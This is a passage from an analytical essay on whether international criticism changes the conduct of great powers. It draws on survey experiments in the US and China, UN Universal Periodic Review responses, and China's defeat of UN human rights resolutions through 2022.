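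Researchers also miss the governments that behaved well because they feared criticism. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* argues that such campaigns can prevent abuse from starting, though they rarely stop abuse already under way. Its example is the Zapatista rebellion of 1994, when the Mexican army had a small guerrilla group surrounded and many people expected violent reprisals. If fear of publicity restrains a government in a case like this, there is no atrocity to condemn, and a study of condemned governments will not count the success. If weak states are easier to deter than strong ones, such studies will also understate how much a state's power matters.

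### Do weaker states really respond more?

Great powers account for very few of the observations. In Hafner-Burton's analysis of terror, China, the United States and Russia (with the Soviet Union before it) can account for at most 51 of about 1,800 country-years, or under 3 per cent. Those 51 are not independent observations, since one year in China is much like the next. With only three great powers, no statistical method can reveal much about how they behave. In the aid studies, the United States appears only as a donor.

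Aid dependence is also hard to separate from other conditions that could affect how a government reacts to criticism. Countries that depend on aid are usually poor, and many have weak courts, small bureaucracies and unstable or authoritarian governments. A better test would compare how two equally poor autocracies, one dependent on aid and the other on oil, react to similar criticism. It would also have to account for their alliances, given what Nielsen found.

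The timing of criticism can mislead even when the countries compared are well matched. Suppose a government's terror rating is usually 4, jumps to 7 during a bad year and then returns to 4. Critics would speak up in the bad year, and the recovery would look like their doing. If they speak up at the start of a crackdown, the killings that follow look like a backlash. Controlling for earlier conduct reduces both problems but cannot remove either, because critics can see trouble coming that last year's rating does not reflect. Snyder (2019), who is sceptical of shaming as a strategy, describes the findings as mixed and conditional, with causes that are hard to sort out.

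The data are consistent with the claim that criticism works mainly on weaker and aid-dependent states, but they do not show it. Franklin's results for Latin America, and Murdie and Davis's more widely, give some support to a narrower claim, that criticism has more effect when economic ties or pressure from other countries back it. There is better evidence that donors punish selectively and spare their friends. On aid dependence, Esarey and DeMeritt's result points against the first claim.

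The data are even less useful for studying secrecy. Hafner-Burton's counts of criticism do not distinguish between types of abuse, so they cannot show whether governments respond less when the subject is defence or intelligence. A programme that no outsider has discovered draws no criticism and does not affect the government's rating, so a state that hid all its abuses would look the same in the data as one that committed none.

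## Survey experiments on how citizens of powerful states react to foreign criticism

Survey experiments avoid the selection effects found in cross-country statistics because researchers randomly assign who hears the criticism. Each person reads one version of a short news item. One version might report that a government broke a promise, and another might add that foreign governments condemned it. Because the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, a difference in their answers too large to be chance is the effect of the criticism.

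These experiments measure only one way that foreign criticism can hurt a government, by causing it political trouble at home. But they work well for studying great powers, because researchers can survey thousands of citizens of a single country.

### Americans and the Paris Agreement

The most detailed American evidence is about climate change. Countries that joined the 2015 Paris Agreement set their own targets and face no legal or economic penalty for missing them, so the agreement relies on social pressure, as peer review does. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz, 2022) reports four experiments on whether that pressure affects American voters.

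In the first experiment, 2,884 adults imagined a future in which the United States had joined and pledged to cut its carbon emissions by 25 per cent. Each then read that the government had passed no new laws, had cut emissions by 5 per cent, or had made the full cut. Half also read that many countries had criticised the United States and said it should be ashamed of itself. Everyone then said whether they approved of what the government had done.

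| What the government did | Approval without criticism | Approval with criticism | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new laws | 17% | 16% | −1 |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% | −22 |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as pledged | 73% | 70% | −3 |

Criticism mattered when the government had done part of what it promised. Tingley and Tomz had expected this, because people with mixed feelings are easier to persuade. Without criticism, making the full cut instead of the small one would raise a government's approval by only 9 points. If foreign countries criticised the government only when it fell short, the gain would be about 30 points.

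This is a large effect in the most powerful country in the world, and it counts against the idea that great powers are immune to criticism on ordinary subjects. It also fits Simmons's theory of domestic pressure. However, criticism had no effect on approval when the government had ignored its pledge altogether, since few people approved of that already.

The effect also depended on party. Criticism cut approval of the 5 per cent reduction by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. When the government had kept its pledge in full, criticism lowered approval among Democrats by 9 points and raised it among Republicans by 5.

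Two further experiments added a reply from the government. When it apologised and promised to do more (1,160 people), it lost only 8 points from criticism of the 5 per cent cut, instead of 22. When it told other countries not to meddle (1,214 people), it still lost 16. Defiance helped with Republicans and Independents but backfired with Democrats. An apology is easy to make, and Tingley and Tomz do not know how long the public would accept one that led to nothing. A government that supports a recommendation in Geneva and then does little about it might escape blame in the same way.

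The last experiment, with 2,878 people in January 2021, varied who did the criticising. Approval fell by between 13 and 19 points in every version, and criticism from allies was not clearly more effective than criticism from other countries, although Terman's theory predicts that it should be. But the survey described the other countries only as "countries that were not US allies", which could mean Brazil or Switzerland as easily as China, so it did not test criticism from a rival. Xiaojun Li argues that rivalry affects how Americans see international bodies. In his example, the International Court of Justice loses legitimacy with Americans when a judge from a rival superpower casts the deciding vote against the United States. If he is right, the nationality of the reviewers could affect how Americans receive a review's findings.

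### Prisons, torture and war crimes

Americans also respond to treaties on some human rights subjects. Opinio Juris' *Survey Says* (2014) presents an experiment by the legal scholar Adam Chilton on solitary confinement in American prisons, which is not a security matter. Telling people that the practice violated human rights treaties the United States had signed raised their support for reform, while telling them that it violated human rights had no effect. A reviewer who can cite a specific promise may therefore have more influence than one who appeals to general principles.

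Torture is closer to national security. Wallace's *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (2013) used an experiment to examine how international law affects public support for torture. Tingley and Tomz cite his work among studies showing that citizens disapprove of broken commitments even when no foreigner complains. Greenhill and Reiter's *Naming and Shaming, Government Messaging, and Backlash Effects* (2022) studied criticism under the UN Convention against Torture together with the government's own messages.

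The government's reply may be especially important on security subjects. *Strategies of Contestation*, which tests replies to alleged breaches of the rules on torture, trade and chemical weapons, assumes that citizens judge a government on its morality, performance, respect for law and allegiance. Leaders choose the reply that appeals to whichever of these their supporters value most. The experiment found that such replies can soften the public's reaction and even turn an accusation to political advantage, although supporters' views limit what a leader can get away with. Leaders probably have better justifications available on security, since a government accused of torturing suspects can say that it was protecting the country, which is hard to say about an illegal tariff.

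The International Criminal Court may act on war crimes only when a country's own institutions fail to, and its supporters hope that this restraint will make it more acceptable. Zvobgo and Chaudoin (2022) tested this argument on 10,402 people in the United States, Israel, Georgia, the Philippines and South Africa, and found very limited evidence that it raised public support for the court. The study tested a defence of the court rather than criticism of a government, so it provides little direct evidence about shaming.

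The American evidence on security is therefore weaker than the evidence on climate, and it does not settle whether voters care less about foreign criticism when the subject is security. The experiments also provide almost no evidence about the effects of secrecy, because the researchers tell every participant what the government did.

### American criticism in China

In China, criticism from a rival made people more satisfied with their government's record. Gruffydd-Jones (2018), in *Citizens and Condemnation*, surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users in February 2016. One group read nothing beforehand. The other two read that a spokeswoman for either the United States or the African Union had criticised the state of women's rights in China and said the government must improve them.

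People who read the American criticism were 6.6 percentage points less likely than those who read nothing to say that women's rights were not good enough. They were also 7.7 points less willing to sign a petition for improvements. For comparison, the gap between women and men on the first question was about 12 points. The African Union's criticism had no effect.

Gruffydd-Jones attributes this to national pride. When criticism looks like a rival's attack on the nation, people stop thinking about women's rights and start thinking of reasons their country is doing well. The effect was stronger among people with more national pride. It disappeared when respondents later read that the spokeswoman blamed the government and not the Chinese people. In separate interviews with 100 people in public places, many dismissed American comments as an attempt to attack China. Few reacted as angrily to comments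 from the African Union, but interviewees often called it hypocritical, so a neutral critic may avoid a backlash without persuading anybody.

*Hostile Forces* (Gruffydd-Jones 2022) describes a second survey, of 1,211 people in 2018, that used more realistic news stories. In one, the authorities closed a fictional women's rights centre. This story slightly increased concern about women's rights, and 67.5 per cent of those who read it were willing to "like" a social media post calling for the centre to reopen. When the story also mentioned American pressure to reopen the centre, that share fell by 9.5 points, and the share choosing to donate to a women's rights group fell by 12.4 points. Telling people that China ranked poorly on gender equality made no difference.

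Some respondents read that the centre was Tibetan. This is the closest the surveys come to a security subject, because the Chinese government treats Tibet as a matter of territorial integrity. Without American criticism, people were slightly more willing to support the Tibetan centre than the Chinese one. With that criticism, they were 6.3 points less likely to like the post and 10.5 points less likely to donate. The same foreign criticism therefore did more harm when it touched on territory. This supports the view that critics have a harder time on security subjects, though the reason here is unrelated to hidden evidence.

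Gruffydd-Jones also tested two replies from the Communist Party. Willingness to like the post fell by 8.2 points when the party accused the United States of using human rights to threaten China's stability, but rose when it only told the Americans not to interfere. As in the first survey, the backlash disappeared when the Americans blamed only China's top leaders.

The people who reacted worst to American criticism were patriotic, but many were also liberal, urban and well educated. Such people would otherwise be the most likely to complain about the treatment of women, so the criticism may deprive activists of some potential supporters.

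The United States and China are both great powers, and their citizens reacted in opposite ways, so power alone cannot explain the results. The two sets of experiments also differed in subject and critic, which makes the cause hard to identify. Climate may be an easier subject for foreign critics. New Security Beat argues that leaders hostile to climate policy may persuade their citizens to doubt foreign critics' motives, but will struggle to rally them against climate norms themselves. Neither set of surveys included Russians. Like China's government, Russia's controls much of the news and regards the United States as a rival, so Russians might well react as Chinese citizens did, though this is a guess.

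### What the Communist Party lets people read

Survey participants read criticism that they might never see otherwise. In China, the Communist Party largely decides whether citizens see it. Gruffydd-Jones collected 1,337 instances of foreign pressure over human rights from 1979 to 2011 and found that the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, had reported 228 of them, or about one in six.

American pressure was more than twice as likely to appear in the newspaper as pressure from other Western sources, and more than ten times as likely as pressure from non-Western countries. The newspaper reported about five times as much American pressure in the four weeks after a confrontation between the Chinese and American governments as it did at other times. It reported less after official Chinese visits to the United States.

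The party also prefers vague criticism. The paper reported only 0.4 per cent of the criticisms that gave new details of particular abuses, such as the names of people tortured. When Turkish ministers accused China of genocide after violence in the city of Urumqi in 2009, Chinese state media kept quiet. In 2020 they gave plenty of coverage to Chris Patten, Hong Kong's last British governor, when he criticised the territory's security laws, but left out his remark a few days later that Xi Jinping was a "lout".

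Readers in China therefore mostly see general complaints from a hostile power, often at a tense moment, which is the kind of criticism that backfires. Criticism that is detailed, comes from a neutral source or targets named leaders might work better, but the party tends to censor it. In the 1990s Chinese media presented even draft UN resolutions on China's human rights as American plots, although European countries often led them and many signatories were not Western.

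Gruffydd-Jones cannot prove that the party selects stories to produce a backlash. The party might instead be trying to reply before people hear the news elsewhere, which would fit the finding that stories covered by the *New York Times* were almost twice as likely to appear. But fame does not explain why the newspaper ignored some notorious accusations and printed obscure ones.

### From survey answers to government decisions

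A shift in public opinion may never affect what the government does. Tingley and Tomz asked people whether they approved of a policy, and they note that approval of a politician would probably change less because it depends on many other things. They also measured how people would react if they heard the criticism, but many voters would never hear it.

The Chinese government can respond to foreign pressure even when the public resents that pressure. After police arrested a group of feminist activists in March 2015, foreign governments protested publicly and privately. The authorities released the activists on bail a month later, by most accounts because the pressure was embarrassing. The two experiments suggest that such protests would have made ordinary citizens less sympathetic to the activists. Foreign criticism can therefore succeed in a single case while weakening a domestic campaign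 that might have changed the law.

That campaign matters because public opinion affects policy in China. Gruffydd-Jones gives the example of death penalty convictions, which fell by 75 per cent between 2002 and 2013. He credits reforms that followed public anger over wrongful executions.

Nobody knows how long the effects in these surveys last. People answered within minutes of reading the item, and Gruffydd-Jones concedes that he may have captured only momentary annoyance. Franklin found a short-lived effect in Latin America, which is a reason for caution. Research ethics also limit what the surveys can cover, because asking people in China about torture or police violence could put them at risk. Gruffydd-Jones chose women's rights because Chinese people can discuss the subject fairly freely, and he thinks readers might react differently to news of physical abuse.

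### Opinion on AI rules

Recent surveys on AI measure which rules people want, not how they would react if their government broke one. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical sets of rules with randomly varied features (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. The two publics whose governments matter most therefore favor international regulation least, although both strongly support regulating AI in some form.

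Across the seven countries together, people's preference for international rules was stronger for AI in warfare than for AI in workplaces or policing. Americans in particular seem to see no conflict between military AI and international cooperation. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), they gave various military uses, including picking targets for air strikes, an average appropriateness rating of 4.88 out of 7. They also gave an average of 5.09 to statements such as the claim that international rules help to secure peace.

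The Chinese public would probably react badly to an American accusation that China had broken an AI pledge, because it would come from a rival and concern a technology that China treats as strategic. The accusation might also have to be vague if the proof came from intelligence that Washington did not want to reveal. American voters would probably be more receptive to an accusation against the United States, at least if Washington had kept part of its pledge and critics could show which part it had broken.

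## UN human rights reviews of the United States, China and Russia compared

States' answers to recommendations in the Universal Periodic Review record how great powers respond to criticism on both ordinary and security subjects. These answers show only what a government is willing to say, and accepting a recommendation has almost no immediate consequences.

The Council publishes these answers as addenda to its reports. China's latest are in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2024). The table also draws on the equivalent reports for China (2019), the United States (2015 and 2021) and Russia (2013 and 2023), and on UPR Info's *Russia's responses to recommendations* (2019). It covers the two latest completed reviews each for the United States and China, and the three latest for Russia. The United States has no newer reply because it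 declined to take part in its 2025 review.

| State and year of review | Received | Supported in full | Supported in part | Not supported | Supported at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | 343 | 155 | 105 | 83 | 76% |
| United States, 2020 | 347 | 175 | 105 | 67 | 81% |
| China, 2018 | 346 | 284 | 0 | 62 | 82% |
| China, 2024 | 428 | 290 | 8 | 130 | 70% |
| Russia, 2013 | 231 | 149 | 14 | 68 | 71% |
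| Russia, 2018 | 317 | 191 | 34 | 92 | 71% |
| Russia, 2023 | 360 | 167 | 35 | 158 | 56% |

By this measure the United States and China look similar, and Russia was not far behind until its full-scale war in Ukraine. But the rates depend heavily on how recommendations are counted. In its reply to the 2020 review, the United States fully supported 175 recommendations, or 50 per cent. An American official told the Council that her government had accepted 81 per cent "in whole or in part". According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Adopts Universal Periodic Review Outcomes* (2021), the Council's president then announced 263 as supported, or 76 per cent, and listed another 17 as clarified.

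The Council dealt with three much weaker states on the same morning. By the president's count, Bulgaria supported 83 per cent of its recommendations, Croatia 87 per cent and the Marshall Islands 94 per cent. The United States supported a smaller share than any of them, which is consistent with the idea that power makes a government less willing to accept criticism. But the gap is small, and so is the sample of four states, which each received different recommendations. Weaker states also reject some recommendations, and speakers complained that Croatia had turned down ones about the abuse of migrants.

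### Friendly states and easy recommendations

China's acceptance rate fell from 82 to 70 per cent between its last two reviews because the number of recommendations it refused more than doubled, from 62 to 130. The number it accepted rose slightly, from 284 to 298 (counting eight accepted in part). China may have become more stubborn, or critics may have asked more often for things that it always refuses. Russia's case is clearer, because between 2018 and 2023 it received more recommendations and accepted fewer.

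The acceptance rate depends just as much on the number of easy recommendations. Suppose a government accepts every easy recommendation and refuses every hard one. If it receives 60 easy ones and 40 hard ones, its rate is 60 per cent. If friendly governments then add 100 easy ones, the rate rises to 80 per cent, although the government is no more willing to change.

States friendly to China make such recommendations. According to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Strategies for Making China's 4th UPR Effective in Stopping Atrocity Crimes*, a briefing paper by an advocacy group, most of the 284 recommendations China accepted in 2018 were too weak or vague for anyone to verify progress. Many were to "continue" something, which assumes that China was already doing it. In the Permanent Mission of India in Geneva's *Statement by India under Agenda Item 6* (2024), India said it appreciated China's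 acceptance of all three of its recommendations, each of which begins with "Continue".

Some recommendations from friendly states endorse conduct that other states criticise. In 2018 Syria urged China to keep fighting "terrorism and extremism and separatist tendencies", and Belarus urged it to keep implementing its Counter-Terrorism Law. In 2024 Venezuela asked China to keep opposing interference in its affairs over Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Tibet. China accepted all of these, and each counts as much towards its acceptance rate as Iceland's request that it investigate and prosecute domestic violence.

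Critics can also win acceptance by asking for less. The UN Human Rights Council's main 2024 report on China gives the text of each recommendation, which can easily be matched with China's reply. Latvia asked China to "consider" ratifying the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and China accepted. Ireland, Portugal and four other states asked it to ratify the covenant, and China only noted their recommendations. Human Rights Watch points out that China rejected every call to implement the UN's 2022 report on Xinjiang but accepted Indonesia's milder request to strengthen protection of freedom of religion.

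The United States was equally sensitive to wording in its first review, in 2010. *Sylvester on the US Response to the Recommendations* (Chesney 2011) reproduces the 33 recommendations that Washington classed as national security matters. The United States supported Viet Nam's recommendation to close the Guantánamo Bay prison without delay, as President Obama had promised, but rejected one from Sudan that called for closing the prison because conditions there violated human rights law.

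A government can even accept a recommendation while saying that it already complies. Germany recommended that China restore full respect for the rule of law in Hong Kong, and China listed this and 25 other recommendations as "accepted and already implemented". Russia uses a similar category. The United States supported Austria's call for a federal crime of torture on the grounds that existing law already complied with the Convention against Torture.

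China treats a high acceptance rate as an endorsement. After the 2018 review, its vice foreign minister, Le Yucheng, cited the rate as proof that China's record enjoyed "wide recognition". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the 290 recommendations accepted in 2024 as constructive and suited to China's conditions. In its closing statement, China promised to implement them and objected to the use of human rights as a political weapon. In its 2023 reply, Russia reaffirmed its commitment to the review and said that the review's effectiveness depended on voluntary cooperation. It refused 158 recommendations and dismissed most of them as duplicates of one another. Amnesty International's *Item 6 Consideration of UPR reports* argues that Russia accepted only broad recommendations that required no real action.

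### Security matters and other subjects

Sorting the recommendations by subject is more informative than the overall rate. The American replies have a national security heading, which includes Guantánamo, drone strikes and surveillance. For China, the nearest equivalent is criticism over Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang. China told reviewers that these issues were in essence about sovereignty, security and unity. FIDH's *China* (2024), a joint statement by an international federation of human rights groups and four other organisations, counted 57 recommendations about these regions. Russia's replies have no separate security heading, but those on the right to life, liberty and security of person cover much of the criticism of its war in Ukraine.

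| State and year of review | Subject | Received | Accepted at least in part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2010 | National security | 33 | 30 | 91% |
| United States, 2015 | National security | 49 | 41 | 84% |
| United States, 2015 | Economic and social rights, indigenous peoples, environment | 34 | 24 | 71% |
| United States, 2020 | National security | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| United States, 2020 | Economic and social rights, indigenous peoples, environment | 41 | 39 | 95% |
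| China, 2024 | Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang | 57 | 19 | 33% |
| China, 2024 | Health, disability and domestic violence | 32 | 32 | 100% |
| Russia, 2023 | Life, liberty and security of person | 32 | 6 | 19% |
| Russia, 2023 | Economic, social and cultural rights | 27 | 27 | 100% |

China and Russia accept far less criticism on security than on social policy. Part of the gap exists because some social policy recommendations are easy to accept. Of the 32 that China received on health, disability and domestic violence, 12 begin with "Continue". The count of 19 accepted recommendations on Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang also overstates how much criticism China accepted. FIDH notes that China accepted several recommendations on Tibetans' cultural and religious rights by claiming it had already carried them out.

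The United States didn't fit this pattern in 2015, when it accepted more of the security recommendations than of the economic and social ones. But many of its acceptances were only partial. It fully supported 33 per cent of the security recommendations and 35 per cent of the economic and social ones. When other states criticised its drone strikes, it agreed to uphold its international obligations and insisted that the strikes already complied with them. A government can answer almost any security recommendation this way without changing its operations. In the following review, the United States refused ten of the 16 security recommendations outright. The recommendations differed between the two reviews, so its attitude had not necessarily hardened.

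Governments also refuse recommendations on subjects that have little to do with defence. In 2015 the United States rejected 30 recommendations on abolishing the death penalty, and in 2024 China rejected all 20 it received on capital punishment. In 2023 Russia accepted seven of 69 on civil and political rights, down from 23 of 50 under a similar heading ten years earlier. Those recommendations covered protest, the press and Russia's law on "foreign agents", subjects that bear more on a government's hold on power than on its military secrets. A government's settled policy and its fear of opposition at home may therefore explain refusals as well as national security does.

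China's reasons for rejecting recommendations give some support to the argument from secrecy. In 32 of its 98 outright rejections in 2024, China called the recommendation "based on false information". It also refused requests from Norway, Canada and the United States for unhindered UN access to Xinjiang and Tibet. When a government keeps investigators out, it can dispute their findings, and other states have trouble proving it wrong. China also dismissed the UN's Xinjiang report on procedural grounds, calling it void because the Council had voted in 2022 against a draft decision on it.

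Secrecy explains much less in the case of Russia and Ukraine. The war was public knowledge, and Russia rejected every recommendation about it as irrelevant to the purposes of the review. Russia also refused to discuss Abkhazia and South Ossetia, saying that neither is under its jurisdiction. Better evidence won't change a government's answer when it disputes the reviewers' right to raise the subject.

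Testing the argument from power would require weaker states' replies on security matters, since those states may refuse such recommendations just as often. The American replies from the 2010 review offer a rough test of Terman's theory that criticism from friends carries more weight. Of the 33 security recommendations, the United States fully supported none of the eight from Cuba, Venezuela and North Korea, but all three from Norway, Austria and Switzerland, which made one each. However, Norway asked for investigations into the ill-treatment of detainees, while Cuba told the United States to "stop the war crimes committed by its troops abroad". Because the wording differed so much, the replies can't show how much the critic's identity mattered.

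### What governments did afterwards

By refusing recommendations, a state can shorten the list against which others measure its progress. Before its second review, the United States compiled a list of the first-cycle recommendations, which appears as the UN Human Rights Council's *Annex IV* (2016). It left out recommendations it had not supported because the second review would focus on the supported ones.

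Other states had urged Russia to ratify a UN protocol against the sale of children, child prostitution and child pornography. Russia's review took place on 29 April 2013, according to the UN Human Rights Council, and it ratified the protocol eight days later, on 7 May. That is too soon for the session to have caused the ratification, so the process was almost certainly already under way. The approach of the review might have hastened it, but nothing in Russia's reply suggests so.

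In the same reply, Russia accepted recommendations to join the convention against enforced disappearance, although it promised only to keep giving the matter "close consideration". Five years later it refused the same request because joining would be "premature", according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Position on the Recommendations Presented to the Russian Federation by Foreign Delegations* (2018). Human Rights Watch's *Russia should respect fundamental freedoms* (2018) also contrasts Russia's commitments with its conduct. Russia accepted recommendations to investigate torture in the same year that the UN's torture committee drew attention to its widespread use by Russian police and prison officials.

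The clearest American changes came between the 2020 review and the reply of March 2021. Other states had raised climate change and the "zero tolerance" policy on improper border crossings, under which officials had separated families. By the time the United States replied, it had applied to rejoin the Paris Agreement and ended the border policy. The Advocates for Human Rights' *At the UN Human Rights Council, Biden Administration Does an About-Face* (2021) reports that the Biden administration's answers on systemic racism and police violence also departed from the Trump administration's position. The election of a new president explains these changes better than the review does.

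Guantánamo is the obvious example of a recommendation that the United States accepted but did not carry out. After its first review, the United States supported Viet Nam's recommendation to close the prison. It supported similar ones in 2015 and 2021, and the prison was still open in 2021. The Obama administration said that it wanted to close Guantánamo but had to work with Congress, the courts and other countries. That may well have been sincere, since an accepted recommendation can fail because the officials who accept it lack the power to carry it out.

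In 2018, China accepted Lesotho's recommendation to accelerate human rights education for everyone. Five years later, Chinese Human Rights Defenders judged that it had not done so. The group said that what China called human rights education consisted of studying Xi Jinping's speeches, state policy or existing laws. The group is a critic of the government, but it explains how it reached its verdict, and the recommendation was too vague to test more exactly.

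The best Chinese example of change involves recommendations that China refused. Over several reviews, other states called on it to abolish "re-education through labour", a system of detention, and to exclude evidence obtained through torture from court. According to Chinese Human Rights Defenders, China repeatedly rejected such demands, then gradually adopted some of them in part. Foreign pressure may have helped, or the government may have been responding to anger at home, as it did over the death penalty. China's answers in Geneva did not reflect these changes.

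## How China has defeated votes on its human rights record

Every state goes through the Universal Periodic Review, but a UN body can pass a resolution criticising one government only if enough members vote for it. Such a resolution carries no penalty, but many governments consider even a proposal for one a serious loss of face. Western governments repeatedly proposed resolutions on China in the UN Commission on Human Rights between 1990 and 2004, and none passed. Xinhua's *China foils US' human rights motion again* (2004) counted eleven Chinese victories.

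### How a no-action motion works

China won ten of those eleven with a no-action motion, a proposal that a UN body take no decision on a draft resolution. Members vote on the motion first. If it passes, the draft fails without a debate or a vote on its content.

Governments disagreed about whether this was a proper use of the rules. According to the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Summary Record of the 65th Meeting* (1997), Austria and Britain argued that the rule China cited applied only when two or more drafts addressed the same question. The Netherlands accepted that such motions were legal, but thought they were meant to keep irrelevant business off the agenda. Cuba replied that a majority could use one whenever it thought a resolution was the wrong way to handle a problem.

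The motion let governments help China without defending its record. Sri Lanka and Malaysia voted for it in 1997, saying that dialogue would achieve more. Abstentions also helped China, because the motion needed only more votes in favour than against.

The motion passed in 1990, 1992 and 1993, and in the seven years shown below. The figures come from the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Situation of human rights in China* (1994), its *Summary Record of the 59th Meeting* (1996) and the 1997 record, and for later years from Human Rights Watch (1999, 2001), Weschler (2000) and a US government page, *U.N. Rights Commission Shelves Motion Criticizing China* (2004).

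| Year | For no action | Against | Abstained or absent | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 20 | 16 | 17 | 4 |
| 1996 | 27 | 20 | 6 | 7 |
| 1997 | 27 | 17 | 9 | 10 |
| 1999 | 22 | 17 | 14 | 5 |
| 2000 | 22 | 18 | 13 | 4 |
| 2001 | 23 | 17 | 13 | 6 |
| 2004 | 28 | 16 | 9 | 12 |

The Commission had 53 members in these years, so China had the support of more than half of them only in 1996, 1997 and 2004. The United States backed no resolution in 1991, 1998, 2002 or 2003.

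The drafts were mild. The 1997 text asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to hold a dialogue with China and report on its progress. The 2004 text praised China for reducing poverty before it expressed concern about arrests, trials and restrictions on religion.

### The year the motion failed

China came closest to defeat in March 1995, after its critics started lobbying early. The American national security adviser, Anthony Lake, raised the vote on a trip to Zimbabwe, Gabon and Ethiopia in December 1994, and the head of the American delegation called Latin American capitals (Human Rights Watch, *Chinese Diplomacy, Western Hypocrisy and the U.N. Human Rights Commission*, 1997). President Clinton and Vice President Gore also made calls themselves, according to The Washington Times (2000).

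Poland helped to defeat the motion. It had abstained in 1994, reportedly because China had agreed to support its bid for a seat on the Security Council. China renewed the offer in 1995, but a Warsaw newspaper exposed the deal and Poland voted against the motion. The Philippines also voted against China, after a territorial dispute in the South China Sea.

After the motion failed, the Commission debated China's record for the first time, and the United States and the European Union lobbied hard for the votes of developing countries. Russia had voted to allow the debate but then voted against the resolution, which lost by one vote. Human Rights Watch called Russia's vote unexpected, but a Western diplomat told The Independent (*China escapes UN censure on human rights*) that Russian support had never been likely.

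John Shattuck, an American official, said the session had shown that no country, however large, could avoid scrutiny. A year later the no-action motion passed by 27 votes to 20.

### How China won votes

China sent senior officials to many of the Commission's members after the 1995 session. In late 1995 they visited Mali, Guinea, Gabon, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire and Egypt, all of which voted for the motion in 1996. While the 1996 session was under way, China promised Peru $350,000 in aid and a $70 million loan and gave Uganda $3.6 million for a stadium, and both countries voted with China.

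Human Rights Watch concedes that it cannot prove any visit or aid package won a particular vote. China also wanted trade and wanted to draw governments away from Taiwan. Several of these countries had voted with China before the visits.

A rough comparison of the 1996 and 1997 votes suggests that Chinese attention and money may have swayed some governments, but not all. All fifteen African members exchanged high-level visits with China after the 1996 vote, and fourteen of them supported the motion in 1997. The exception was South Africa, China's largest trading partner on the continent. In Latin America, Premier Li Peng complained to Brazil about its 1996 vote against the motion, and Brazil abstained in 1997. Li also visited Chile and announced tariff cuts on its farm goods, but Chile voted against China again.

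Trade also made the governments that were supposed to lead the criticism less willing to do so. In March 1996, while Airbus was waiting for a Chinese order worth $2.1 billion, France tried to get Western governments to drop the resolution in return for concessions. The deal fell through, but the European Union did not commit to the resolution until ten days into the session. Washington had also decided to give the resolution less attention than in 1995. By 2000 the European Union was refusing to co-sponsor the American draft.

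China offered private talks as an alternative to public resolutions. In January 1997, just as European officials were about to discuss the next draft, it proposed a meeting in Singapore on human rights. Some European governments used the invitation to delay their decision, and China offered nothing at the meeting. The United States held a human rights dialogue with China in December 2002 and backed no resolution in 2003. In 2004 the United States proposed one, complaining that China had not kept the commitments made at the dialogue.

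China also appealed to other governments' fear of being criticised. Its ambassador told members of the Commission in 1997 that what had happened to China could one day happen to their own countries. Governments that expected criticism could support one another. At one meeting in 1996, Cuba supported China's motion and China voted against a resolution on Cuba.

In *Statement before the Congressional Executive Commission on China*, the political scientist Rana Siu Inboden (2024) describes similar methods in the Universal Periodic Review. She says China's mission sent other governments a note before its January 2024 review, asking for "valuable support" and mentioning their friendly relations with China. She thinks countries reliant on Chinese aid could easily have felt pressure. Because 163 states signed up to speak, each had only 45 seconds. Belarus, whose own human rights record China had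 praised in 2021, submitted a friendly question about China's protection of ethnic minorities.

### The Xinjiang vote of October 2022

The Human Rights Council replaced the Commission in 2006, and for 16 years nobody proposed that it adopt a resolution or decision on China. That changed after the UN human rights office published a report on 31 August 2022 about Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live. The report found that the arbitrary detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups might amount to crimes against humanity. The Council had not commissioned the report, so it had to vote before it could take the matter further.

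The United States and its allies wrote a draft of only two paragraphs, which took note of the report "with interest" and scheduled a debate for the Council's next session, according to the Geneva Observer's *Refusal to discuss the human rights situation in China*. The draft did not condemn China or order an investigation. The sponsors also avoided the part of the agenda reserved for situations that require the Council's attention, and offered not to propose anything else on China for two years.

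Both sides lobbied for weeks. Washington sent a senior delegation to Geneva, while China collected 28 signatures for a statement condemning the report. China's ambassador told reporters that many members understood that "tomorrow it could be them".

This time the Council voted on the draft itself, without a procedural motion, and rejected it on 6 October by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Somalia was the only African member to vote for the debate, according to OpenGlobalRights' *The Human Rights Council's failure to protect Uyghurs in China*. Indonesia and Pakistan, which have large Muslim majorities, voted against it. India, Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Ukraine abstained.

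China presented the result as a successful defence against interference. Its ambassador, Chen Xu, called the report unauthorised and illegal, according to China Daily's *Xinjiang-related draft decision rejected* (2022). He said that Xinjiang was a matter of counterterrorism and separatism, not human rights, and that the Council's resolutions on individual countries all targeted developing ones. Cuba, Venezuela and Bolivia also accused Western governments of using the Council for political ends.

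Critics objected that a human rights body had refused even to discuss the findings of the UN's own human rights office. Sophie Richardson, then at Human Rights Watch, called the vote a betrayal of Uyghur victims, although she was somewhat encouraged by the narrow margin. China's complaint about selective criticism has some merit, since governments do avoid criticizing their friends, but the draft asked only for a debate, in which China could have challenged the evidence.

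Critics can still issue joint statements, which need no majority. In June 2022, before the report appeared, the Netherlands read one to the Council on behalf of 47 countries. In a UN General Assembly committee later that year, 50 countries condemned China's treatment of the Uyghurs.

In *A New – and Old – China Human Rights Agenda at the United Nations* (July 2026), Richardson was still asking the High Commissioner, Volker Türk, to brief the Council on the report and to take up UN experts' requests for a special session on China. Türk had said he stood by the report, but she thought he had spent four years on fruitless talks with Chinese officials. China was among the 144 governments that voted to give him a second term.

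### How much power explains

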